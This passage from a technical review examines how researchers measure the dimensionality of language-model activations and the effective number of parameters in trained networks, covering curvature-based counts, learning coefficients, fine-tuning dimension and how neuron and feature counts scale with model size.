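Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, widened only the hidden layer of the MLP blocks. They trained three sizes of a Llama-style model from scratch on web text, with hidden layers from one to eight times as wide as the residual stream. The table shows the narrowest and widest versions.

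| Model | Hidden-layer width | Participation ratio | Entropy rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | 512 | 11 | 112 |
| 70 million | 4,096 | 46 | 975 |
| 130 million | 768 | 14 | 135 |
| 130 million | 6,144 | 53 | 1,257 |
| 250 million | 768 | 20 | 221 |
| 250 million | 6,144 | 80 | 1,777 |

The entropy rank grew roughly in proportion to the width, with fitted exponents between 0.87 and 1.07. The participation ratio grew more slowly, with exponents between 0.41 and 0.60. An exponent of 0.5 means that a layer four times as wide has twice the participation ratio. Jha and Reagen conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance.

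The evidence for the second set of exponents is weak. In the 250-million-parameter model, the participation ratio was 65 when the hidden layer was twice as wide as the residual stream, but 23 when it was six times as wide. For that model and the smallest one, the uncertainty ranges include both no growth and growth proportional to width. It is much clearer that the ratio is low, at about 1 per cent of the width in the widest layers. All three models are tiny by current standards.

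A very low dimension can be a sign of failed training. When Jha and Reagen moved the normalisation step in the 250-million-parameter model and made the hidden layer 2.67 times as wide as the residual stream, nearly all the variance collapsed into one or two directions. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1,428, compared with 27 for the narrowest version. Normalising the weights prevented the collapse and lowered the perplexity to 25.

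### One quantity in six dimensions

A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why a model might use several dimensions for one number. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum length, so the next token is sometimes a line break. To predict it, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains, using only the tokens it receives. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's residual stream after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150.

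The 150 average vectors lie along a curve. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because the character count alone fixes the position along it, but it bends through several dimensions, six of which account for 95 per cent of the variance among the averages. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten tracked the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two were active at once. The same representation can therefore count as one quantity, six dimensions, ten latents or 150 values. Counting 150 values overstates the representation's precision, because probes that read the count from individual activations were typically off by five characters.

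The model uses these dimensions to predict line breaks. Removing them made those predictions much worse but had little effect on predictions of other tokens. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for a different count, the model's prediction of whether to break the line changed.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction isn't enough, even though a linear readout predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. The first is that a single direction limits how well the model can tell counts apart. If 150 counts lay along a straight line, with gaps large enough to stand out from noise, the vectors for high counts would have to be far longer than those for low ones. The model's normalisation steps also rescale vectors, which would squeeze the high counts together. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be well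 separated.

The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. If each quantity were a single number, an attention head could only multiply the two, and the result would grow with both and would not peak near the end of a line. With more dimensions, the head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest just before the line is full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

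At the other extreme, giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Using six is a compromise that causes some interference between counts that are far apart. The number of characters remaining covers a smaller range, and two dimensions account for 92 per cent of its variance. This is consistent with the idea that the number of dimensions depends on how many values the model has to tell apart.

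### What distorts the measurements

A few coordinates with very large values can make the activations appear to occupy far fewer dimensions than they do. If a hundred eigenvalues are all 1, the participation ratio is 100. Adding one eigenvalue of 1,000 lowers it to 1.2, although the other hundred directions are unchanged. Lee and colleagues met this problem in Pythia-160M, where fewer than 50 directions accounted for 99 per cent of the variance of shuffled text in the middle layers. They traced this to "rogue dimensions", a handful of coordinates with outsized values, and found that raising the threshold to 99.9 per cent reduced the effect. In their experiments the participation ratio was sometimes below the intrinsic dimension, which makes no sense if the ratio is the dimension of a flat space containing all the points, and they chose not to interpret it.

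Sample size also limits the measured dimension. After their average is subtracted, 500 vectors can span at most 499 dimensions, however wide the layer is. Nearest-neighbour estimates also tend to be too low when the true dimension is high, because even the closest points are then far apart. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, tested common estimators on data of known dimension and found that the shortfall grew drastically as the dimension rose.

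The choice of text can reverse which of two groups of activations has the higher estimated dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of Qwen3-8B's activations on 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition, using each point's 128 nearest neighbours. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer. But the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with fewer than four passages each on average, so a noun's 128 neighbours had to include many other nouns. It contained only about 43 prepositions, with over 200 passages each on average, so a preposition's neighbours could all be the same word. The noun estimate therefore mostly measured how words differ from each other, while the preposition estimate mostly measured how one word varies with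 its context. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

The peak in the middle layers remained when the text and neighbourhood size changed, so it is probably not an accident of the sample. But Schulte and Rügamer argue that it can't be a peak in the true intrinsic dimension. Nearly every kind of layer stretches distances by at most some fixed factor, and such a function can't raise the true intrinsic dimension, yet the estimates rise in the early layers. A language model also has only finitely many possible inputs, so its activations form a finite set of points, which has dimension zero.

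The theorem concerns infinitely small distances, whereas the estimates describe a sample at a particular scale. A long, very thin ribbon has two dimensions but looks like a line from a distance, and a layer that stretched it sideways would make it look two-dimensional. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data are separate points, and treat the estimate as the dimension the points would have if they came from a continuous surface. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimate reflects how evenly the variance is spread across directions, because an entropy measure of the eigenvalues rises and falls across the layers much as the estimate does. That resemblance holds within a model, but across the Pythia models the linear dimension grew with width while the intrinsic dimension barely changed, so the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable.

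### Why few dimensions can hold many features

A feature's variance depends on both its strength and how often it is active. Suppose a layer has one feature of strength 10 that is active on half of all inputs, and a thousand features of strength 1 that are each active on one input in 10,000. Their directions are all perpendicular. The common feature has a variance of 25, and the rare ones together have a variance of about 0.1. One dimension accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variance and the participation ratio is about 1, but the layer represents 1,001 features. Any of the rare features could determine the next token when active.

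Features can also share dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found from one set of features may hold many others in superposition. They consider this less likely for the character count, which is active on most tokens and so leaves less room for other features. Even without superposition, a few dimensions can track many combinations of hidden conditions. The transformer described earlier used about 10 dimensions where a joint representation would have needed 242.

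A low intrinsic dimension doesn't limit the number of features either, because it describes only the area immediately around each point. If a layer represented a thousand quantities, each on its own separate curve and each for a different kind of text, the intrinsic dimension would be one everywhere. A high linear dimension also doesn't imply many features, since a single curve can bend through all of the layer's dimensions.

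## How many parameters a trained network effectively uses

If a layer's activations occupy only a few dimensions, many changes to the weights applied to them have no effect. Weights can be redundant in other ways too, so a network's parameter count usually exceeds its *effective degrees of freedom*, the number of independent adjustments that the training data have determined. This number measures the complexity of the rule that produces the network's states, not how many states there are.

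### From coefficients to degrees of freedom

Linear regression predicts a value as a weighted sum of inputs, using the weights, or coefficients, that minimize the squared error. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of coefficients. Statisticians can get the same number without counting coefficients, by adding up how much each prediction changes per unit change in its own observed value.

The simplest model predicts the same value for all n data points, and the best such value is their average. If one data point rises by 1, the prediction for it rises by 1/n. Summed over all n points, these increases total 1, which equals the model's number of coefficients. At the other extreme, a model with n free coefficients can reproduce every point exactly. Each prediction then rises by 1 when its data point does, so the total is n.

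A penalty on large coefficients lowers the total. Suppose the prediction is w × x, and the fit minimises the squared error plus a × w². The best coefficient is

w = (x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_2 + …) / (L + a)

where L is the sum of the squared inputs. If y_1 rises by 1, w rises by x_1/(L + a), and the prediction for that point rises by x_1²/(L + a). Over all the points this adds up to L/(L + a). Without a penalty the model has one degree of freedom, and with a = L it has half of one.

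L is also the curvature of the error, since moving w a distance t away from its least-squares value adds L × t² to the squared error. In a model with many coefficients, the coefficients can move in several independent directions, each with its own curvature L_i, and the model's degrees of freedom are the sum of L_i/(L_i + a) over those directions. A direction adds nearly 1 to the sum when L_i is much larger than a, and nearly 0 when L_i is much smaller.

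| Curvature | Contribution at a = 1 | Contribution at a = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The model has four parameters in both cases, but the effective number depends on the value of a, which works as a tolerance.

### Nudging the data and training again

A neural network has no formula like the one for w, but a researcher can still change the data and measure how much the predictions move. In 1998 the statistician Jianming Ye used this idea to define the *generalised degrees of freedom* of any fitting procedure. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (Zhou and Landsittel, 2026) restates the measure as the sum, over all data points, of how much each point's average fitted value moves per unit of change in the point itself.

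Changing one label at a time would mean training the network thousands of times. Gao and Jojic (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this by changing all the labels at once. They added a tiny random amount ε × b_i to each label y_i, trained again from the same starting weights, and calculated

Σ_i b_i × (new prediction i − old prediction i) / ε

A prediction also responds to changes in other points' labels, but the b_i are independent and average zero, so these contributions tend to cancel. One extra training run was enough for a usable estimate.

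Gao and Jojic's smallest networks learned the exclusive-or rule, which gives "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with nine parameters had four degrees of freedom. They attribute this to symmetries that tie the weights together. But the task has only four different inputs, so a lookup table with one adjustable entry for each would also have four degrees of freedom.

They then trained networks with one to four hidden layers on 5,000 artificial examples. These networks had roughly one degree of freedom for every 100 parameters. For a given number of parameters, deeper networks had fewer degrees of freedom, both on these examples and on MNIST and a set of small colour photographs. Strengthening the penalty on large weights greatly changed the number of degrees of freedom on all three datasets.

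A network's degrees of freedom were fewer than its parameters, and also more useful for predicting error on new data. In theory, a model's total error on new data exceeds its training error by about twice its degrees of freedom. Gao and Jojic used this to rank network designs, then compared the ranking with the error on held-out data. The rank correlation was above 0.98 on every dataset. When they used the raw parameter count instead, the correlation was between −0.67 and −0.95, meaning that the designs predicted to do better tended to have higher error.

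Zhou and Landsittel applied the idea to small networks that predict yes-or-no outcomes. A yes-or-no label cannot change by a tiny amount, so they flipped 10 per cent of the labels at a time, retrained the network, and repeated this until they had flipped every label many times. They compared the result with the gap between how well the network fits its training data and held-out data, and with twice the network's average gain in log-likelihood, a measure of fit, over a model that ignores the inputs.

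In the simulations below, the 200 labels were random and had nothing to do with the inputs. All the networks had ten hidden neurons.

| Inputs | Parameters | Weight penalty | Refitting | Held-out gap | Likelihood gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 on-off | 41 | 0.01 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 4 on-off | 61 | 0.01 | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 0.01 | 39 | 57 | 47 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
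| 8 continuous | 101 | 0.01 | 178 | 404 | 219 |

Two on-off inputs have only four combinations and four inputs have only 16, which is why the numbers in the first two rows are low. The third and fourth rows use the same network and the same kind of data, and differ only in the penalty.

In the last row, a network with 101 parameters has 178 degrees of freedom, measured by refitting. A network that reproduces all 200 labels has close to 200 degrees of freedom, however few parameters it has, because its outputs change to match when it is refitted to changed labels. Each label here is only a yes or a no, while a weight can take finely graded values, so 101 weights can be enough to memorise nearly all the labels. A network's effective number of parameters is usually far below its parameter count, but it can also be higher.

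The held-out gap of 404 is harder to defend, since it exceeds both the number of parameters and the number of data points. The same thing happened in predicting low birth weight from real data on 189 births. A network that used all eight predictors had about 125 degrees of freedom by refitting and 270 by the held-out gap. With only the two best predictors, the mother's weight and any history of premature labour, the figures were 9.3 and 8.8. Zhou and Landsittel conclude that the measures agree when the model suits the data. They prefer refitting because it does not assume that the model is right and its results varied much less from run to run.

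### Reading the number from the curvature

Training a large model repeatedly takes far too much computation, but the sum of L_i/(L_i + a) requires only one trained network. The L_i come from the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss in every direction around the trained weights. David MacKay applied this sum to neural networks in 1992, and *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) revived it for deep networks.

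In one experiment they trained a network with 2,181 parameters to sort 1,000 points in a plane into classes. They then moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 directions with the least curvature. Every point kept its label, but a move of only 0.1 along the three most curved directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes. Changing most combinations of the parameters therefore made hardly any difference to what the network did with these data.

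Maddox and colleagues also used the sum to explain double descent, a pattern in which the error on new data first falls, then rises and finally falls again as a model gets wider. They trained image classifiers of different widths and calculated each one's effective number of parameters from the training images alone. Among classifiers wide enough to fit those images almost perfectly, this number rose and fell with the error on new images. The widest networks had the most parameters but fewer effective ones than some narrower networks. The researchers computed only 100 curvatures for each network, reasoning that most of the others are close to zero. No network's total could therefore exceed 100, so the experiment is better evidence for comparisons between networks than for any particular total.

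A more basic objection is that curvature depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose a ReLU neuron has one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, and has to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. The loss is (uv − 1)². The settings u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both fit perfectly and give the same output for every input. The curvatures are 4 and 0 at the first setting, and about 200 and 0 at the second. With a = 4, the effective number of parameters is 0.5 at the first setting and 0.98 at the second. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and compare only networks that are parameterized in the same way.

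### Changes that leave the function alone

The neuron's second curvature is zero because u can grow while v shrinks in proportion without changing the output. Researchers call such freedom *degeneracy*. Some of it is built into the network's design. In a transformer, for example, only the product of an attention head's value and output matrices affects the result. A head that works with 128 numbers therefore has 128² = 16,384 parameters' worth of freedom in how that product is split between the two matrices.

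Training can add more free adjustments, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe three ways this happens. The first is that a layer's activations do not use all its dimensions, which lowers the effective parameter count. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations and both feed 1,000 neurons in the next layer, each weight from one can rise while the matching weight from the other falls by the same amount. This gives 1,000 free adjustments.

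The second way is that later layers do not respond to some direction in a layer's output. Weights that affect only that direction can then change, at least by small amounts, without raising the loss.

The third involves synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. When they are on, these neurons only multiply and add, so their weights can be mixed together without changing the network's output, as long as the next layer's weights undo the mixing. Ten synchronised neurons can have up to 10² = 100 free adjustments of this kind, compared with ten (one rescaling each) for neurons that all switch differently. A layer with fewer distinct switching patterns therefore uses fewer effective parameters, which links the parameter count to activation patterns.

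In real networks, activations are never exactly equal and neurons rarely vary exactly together, so a researcher has to decide how large a change in the output to ignore. The count also depends on which inputs are used. Bushnaq and colleagues measure change by comparing the altered network's outputs with the original's on the training data, so a weight that matters only for other kinds of input appears to be unused.

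### The learning coefficient

Curvature has a further weakness, which is that a loss can have no curvature in a direction and still rise. The *learning coefficient* deals with this by measuring volume. Take all the parameter settings near the trained one whose loss is at most ε higher, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, m is a whole number that usually matters little, and λ is the learning coefficient. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters.

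Two-parameter losses show how it works. The areas below are for x and y between −1 and 1.

| Loss | Low-loss region | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area at ε = 0.000001 | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x² + y² | disc | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 | 1 |
| x² | strip | 0.040 | 0.0040 | 1/2 |
| x²y² | cross | 0.22 | 0.032 | 1/2 |

For x² + y², the region is a disc of area πε, so dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100. For x², y doesn't affect the loss, and the same change divides the area by only 10. For x²y², the loss is zero along both axes, and the region is a cross whose arms get thinner as ε falls. The same change divides its area by 7 here, and this factor approaches 10 as ε approaches zero.

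*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that the learning coefficient λ is d/2 when the data determine all d of a model's parameters. For other models, λ can be smaller. Twice λ is therefore comparable to a parameter count. The disc has two effective parameters, and the strip and the cross have one each. At the centre of the cross, the curvature is zero in every direction, so counting the directions with nonzero curvature would give zero effective parameters there.

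The exact definition lets ε shrink to zero, but in practice ε is finite, and the count can depend on its size. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a single parameter w with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. When w is very close to zero, the first term dominates and λ is 1/2. Further out, the second term dominates and λ is 1/4. The change happens at a loss of around c⁴, so with c = 0.1, w counts as half an effective parameter if ε is much larger than 0.0001 and as a whole one if ε is much smaller. Bushnaq and colleagues propose stating the count at a chosen ε, but they say that how to choose it is an open problem.

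### Estimating it by letting the weights wander

Nobody can calculate the volume for a large network directly. The usual method, which Lau and others introduced, starts from the trained weights and lets them drift at random. Two forces hold them back. One pushes towards lower loss, with a strength nβ, and the other pulls towards the starting point, with a strength γ. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the drift − loss at the start)

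In each direction where the loss rises quadratically, the drift adds 1/(2nβ) to the loss on average once it has settled. This average is the same for steep and gentle directions because the drift covers a smaller distance in steep ones. Multiplying the increase by nβ gives 1/2 for each such direction and 0 for each free direction.

That calculation leaves out the pull towards the starting point, which Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) include in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. For a quadratic loss, their estimate is exactly half the sum of L_i/(L_i + a), with a = γ/(nβ). The method was meant to improve on curvature, but it has the same tolerance built in, as a.

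Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the learning coefficient for Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at many points during training. The estimates were in the hundreds. Even doubled, they are a tiny fraction of the parameter count, and the researchers list them as unrealistic. If the loss were exactly quadratic, their settings of γ = 300 and nβ = 30 would mean a = 10, and directions with a curvature well below 10 would add little to the estimate. The settings could therefore explain much of why the estimates are so low.

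### Checking the estimates against compression

The true learning coefficient of a large transformer is unknown, so Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check. If many parameter settings work almost equally well, rounding the weights coarsely should raise the loss only slightly. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of values and looked for the smallest number of values that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. A model with a higher learning coefficient should need more values.

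Over long stretches of training, the relationship was close to a straight line, with an R² of at least 0.98. The fits exclude some checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), including some left out because training seemed to have become unstable.

This is weaker support than the figure suggests, because in most of the models both the estimated coefficient and the number of values needed rose steadily during training. Urdshals and colleagues point out that plotting the number of values against training time gives similar curves. Any quantity that grows steadily during training would pass much the same test. A loss increase of 0.5 is also large, since it reduces the probability the model assigns to the correct next token to about 60 per cent of its former value, on a geometric average.

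Other forms of compression gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less compression, but for the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. Adding random noise in proportion to each weight harmed models with higher estimates more, as expected. Noise of a fixed size gave a less regular pattern, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads at random produced curves too uneven to compare.

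The sampling has several sources of error. Some conditions of the theorems behind it do not hold for all neural networks. The estimates change with nβ, although in theory they should not, and the value theory recommends is too small to give stable results. According to Urdshals and colleagues, *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* proves that nβ works like a resolution dial on the loss. They therefore compare a model only with itself at other points in training, under fixed settings. They also changed the step size of the drift between model sizes, which is another reason not to read their figures as a growth curve.

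The sampling method gives accurate results for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose exact coefficients are known. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) gives exact values for more models and suggests running the sampling method on them, but its analysis does not extend to a full transformer. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume around a network from a small number of samples, without a long drift.

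### A spectrum without a gap

Ji and colleagues tested how far the weights drift in Pythia-1B. They changed the weights of one attention head or MLP block at a time and measured the effect on a task where the model has to close nested brackets. Under standard settings, each weight drifted by several times its typical size, and the model's predictions changed. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this held them so tightly that the result reflected the pull rather than the loss. Standard estimates at this scale therefore describe a region that extends well beyond the immediate neighborhood of the trained model. That may be why they track compression, since rounding the weights until the loss rises by 0.5 also moves the model far from where it started.

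They then kept to weight changes small enough to preserve the predictions, and calculated the curvatures for all 144 heads and MLP blocks at 154 points in training. For changes this small, the learning-coefficient estimate was almost exactly half the curvature count. The correction for effects other than curvature was typically 0.03 per cent at a = 0.0001.

The curvatures had no gap between large and small values, although Maddox and colleagues had described such a gap as typical. If there had been a gap, any tolerance a inside it would have given about the same count. In Pythia-1B, lowering a from 0.0001 to 0.000001 made the count roughly 16 times larger. One attention head in this model has about 2.1 million parameters, and no value of a is clearly the right one for counting how many of them are in use.

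The number of determined directions in a part of the network is also a poor guide to that part's importance. Ji and colleagues had separately identified 26 heads and MLP blocks that carry out the bracket task by switching parts off and seeing how the predictions changed. As these parts became more important during training, the sum of their curvatures tended to rise, but their number of determined directions hardly rose. They seem to have gained influence by relying more on directions that the data had already determined. These results come from one model and one artificial task. In the finished model, sampling estimates for the 144 parts had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of switching each part off, but this fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text.

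### Fine-tuning with a few hundred numbers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a new task. It seems to need remarkably few parameters, and researchers measure how few by restricting the directions in which the weights can move. They write the new weights as

w = w_0 + P z

where w_0 is the original model, z is a short list of numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that spreads z over all the weights. Training adjusts only z. The shortest z that still solves the task to a chosen standard is what Li and others, in 2018, called the task's intrinsic dimension. (It has nothing to do with the intrinsic dimension of activations.)

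A random restriction can work because a task usually has many solutions. Suppose a model has three parameters and its solutions form a line. A random plane will almost certainly cross that line, but a random line will almost certainly miss it. The task therefore needs a z with two numbers, which is the number of conditions a solution must meet. By the same argument, a model with D parameters and a flat set of solutions of dimension s needs a z with D − s numbers.

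According to Urdshals and colleagues, Aghajanyan and others reported in 2021 that training only 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. A stricter threshold could require more numbers.

Findings like this led to low-rank adaptation, now a common way to fine-tune language models. It leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but the smallest such update has only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 trainable parameters.

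The 200 numbers only adjust how RoBERTa applies the vocabulary and grammar already in w_0 to the new task, so 200 is not the number of parameters the whole model uses. At 16 bits each, 200 numbers take up 400 bytes, which is far too little to hold a vocabulary or a grammar. A task close to what the model can already do should need a short z, even if the original training determined millions of directions. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how the length of z a task needs relates to the effective dimension of the full model.

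## How the counts change with model size

Most counts of a network's states or features rise with its size, but they respond to different kinds of growth. Developers can make a transformer wider or deeper, and they can also train it on more text without changing its size at all. Leaving out the vectors for the vocabulary, a standard transformer has about

12 × layers × width²

parameters. Doubling the number of layers therefore doubles the parameters, and doubling the width quadruples them. Larger models in a family are usually both wider and deeper, so comparing a small one with a large one rarely shows which change made the difference.

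### Dictionaries for models of different sizes

Gao and colleagues directly tested how the number of latents a model needs depends on its size. They trained sparse autoencoders on a series of models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, keeping 32 latents active per token and varying the size of the dictionary. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

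Larger models may need more latents because they have more features, or because their vectors are usually wider. In the Pythia models, the activations of wider models also spread over more dimensions. Thirty-two active latents can cover at most 32 dimensions at a time, which is a smaller part of a wide vector than of a narrow one. A larger model might also use more features per token without having more in total. Repeating the experiment with more active latents for the larger models would help separate these explanations.

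*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) reports the opposite trend. It compares ready-made autoencoders for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, and finds lower error for larger models. The autoencoders also differed in dictionary size and sparsity, so this is not a failed replication. The one for Gemma had about 0.03 per cent of its latents active at a time, compared with 0.0039 per cent for GPT-2 and 0.00026 per cent for Pythia. The paper attributes the trend to these differences in sparsity.

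### Neurons that different models share

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how neuron counts change with model size without training a dictionary. They ran about 10 million tokens of text through two independently trained models and compared the activity of every MLP neuron in one with that of every one in the other. They counted a pair of neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, or 40,000 to 2 million neurons.

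The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so shared neurons make up a smaller fraction of the larger model. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. The matching procedure probably did not create this trend, because untrained networks had few matches and the number did not grow steadily with size. Scrambling the order of one model's activations also left only about 20 to 100 matches.

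Larger models often train on more text, which could also explain the growth. To check this, the researchers compared pairs of Pythia models at several points in training. The models in each pair had the same size and training recipe but different random seeds.

| Parameters | Neurons | Shared after 52 billion tokens | Shared after 300 billion tokens | Final share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
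| 14 million | 3,072 | 513 | 517 | 17% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 784 | 778 | 13% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,394 | 1,535 | 12% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,186 | 3,156 | 9% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,154 | 5,178 | 5% |

The largest model had 32 times as many neurons as the smallest and ten times as many shared neurons. Training on almost six times as much text made little difference to the number of shared neurons. The amount of text mattered more at the start of training. After 2 billion tokens, the largest model had 9,770 shared neurons, nearly twice its final number. The experiment separates the effect of model size from that of training data, but not the effect of width from that of depth, since both add neurons.

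Shared neurons also seemed to become more selective in larger models, and more of their strongest responses were to code and mathematics. One neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to JavaScript so reliably that the researchers could use it to pick out nearly all the JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several programming languages.

The number of shared neurons is not the number of features, because it leaves out any feature that is spread over many neurons. To explain their results, Dravid and colleagues built a mathematical model in which features compete for neurons of their own. The r-th most important feature has an importance proportional to r^−β, with β above 1, and s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron represents it. The network maximises

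Σ_r r^−β × log(1 + s_r)

while the sum of all the s_r can be at most proportional to N, the number of neurons. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner gains little. The best solution is

s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff r_0, and zero for less important features. Adding up the s_r gives a total that grows as r_0^β. Since this total can only grow in proportion to N, r_0 grows as N^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to match across models. The exponent of 0.68 for the finished Pythia models corresponds to a β of about 1.47.

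The mathematical model also assumes that a network has more features than neurons, and that the number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons. Dravid and colleagues did not measure this, and their curve cannot be used to test it, because features beyond the cutoff do not affect the predicted number of shared neurons. The prediction would be the same whether the total number of features grew in proportion to the number of neurons or a thousand times faster.

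### Learning more features, or separating them better

There is much more evidence on how a model's prediction error changes with its size than on how these counts change. As models grow, their error tends to fall towards a constant, and the part above the constant follows a power law. Researchers call this pattern a neural scaling law. Only some explanations of it require larger models to have more features.

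Eric Michaud, who later led the study of how autoencoders divide latents among features, proposed the *quantisation model* with others in 2023. In this model, knowledge comes in separate pieces that a network has either learned or not, and networks learn the most often used pieces first. Suppose the i-th most common piece matters for a share of tokens proportional to i^−α, with α above 1. A network that has learned the first n pieces still makes errors on the rest, and adding up their shares gives a loss proportional to

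n^−(α−1)

With α = 1.5, learning four times as many pieces halves this loss. If each piece takes a fixed number of parameters, the number of pieces learned, n, is proportional to the parameter count, and the loss follows a power law in model size. Larger models have lower loss here because they have learned more pieces.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) showed that a network's loss can also follow a power law when the number of features is fixed. They trained small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with a layer of m dimensions. When training tended to shrink the feature vectors, the networks represented only the most common features, and the loss came mainly from the features left out, as in the quantisation model. When training pushed every vector towards a length of one, the networks represented all the features. The loss then fell roughly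 as 1/m, whether the feature frequencies declined slowly or fairly steeply.

Features interfere less in a wider network because their directions overlap less on average. A feature j of strength 1 adds (w_i · w_j)² to the squared error for another feature i, where w_i and w_j are the two features' directions. In a network of width m, a length-one vector's squared overlaps with m perpendicular directions add up to one, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference. In one set of experiments, there were 10,240 features at every width, and the wider networks did better only because the features' directions overlapped less.

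For steeper frequency distributions, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell as m^(−2(α−1)) instead. In these networks, about m²/2 features had long vectors with small overlaps, while the others had shorter vectors that overlapped more. Liu and colleagues think most of the remaining loss comes from the features with shorter vectors. They have an argument for each of the two exponents, but they could not derive the value of α at which one replaces the other.

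### Testing the idea on language models

Liu and colleagues examined models from the GPT-2, OPT, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns a model's final vector into scores for the next token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/width. After allowing for a part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04.

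In published results for Chinchilla, a series of models from DeepMind, the size-dependent part of the loss falls as the parameter count to the power −0.35, and the parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52. This part of the loss therefore falls as width to the power −0.88.

Both exponents are close to the predicted −1, but the wider models were usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the loss depends on width and part on depth, and that the two parts shrink together when a model's width and depth are near their best balance. They did not measure the part that depends on depth or study the effect of more training data. They also note that above 70 billion parameters, models seem to have grown mainly in depth, so a rule about width may describe them less well.

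Width and depth can offset each other. In 2020, Kaplan and others compared a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 to one with 6 layers and a width of 4,288. The two had similar numbers of parameters, and their losses were within 3 per cent of each other. If interference fell as 1/width, the wider model would have had 63 per cent less of it, so having fewer layers must have cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

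Shi and colleagues note that measurements of the output matrix do not establish why the loss falls in the rest of the network. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the feature frequencies. Their analysis treats tokens as features, and models in the same family usually have vocabularies of about the same size, so the number of features stays nearly constant as the models grow. A falling loss is consistent with both a nearly constant number of features and the quantisation model, so it is not evidence that larger models have more features.

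### Whether features grow with the square of width

A rough estimate of the number of features in a layer is the square of its width. Llama models with 70 billion parameters have a width of 8,192, so the estimate for one of their layers is 8,192², or about 67 million features. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, so applying the estimate to that model requires guessing its width.

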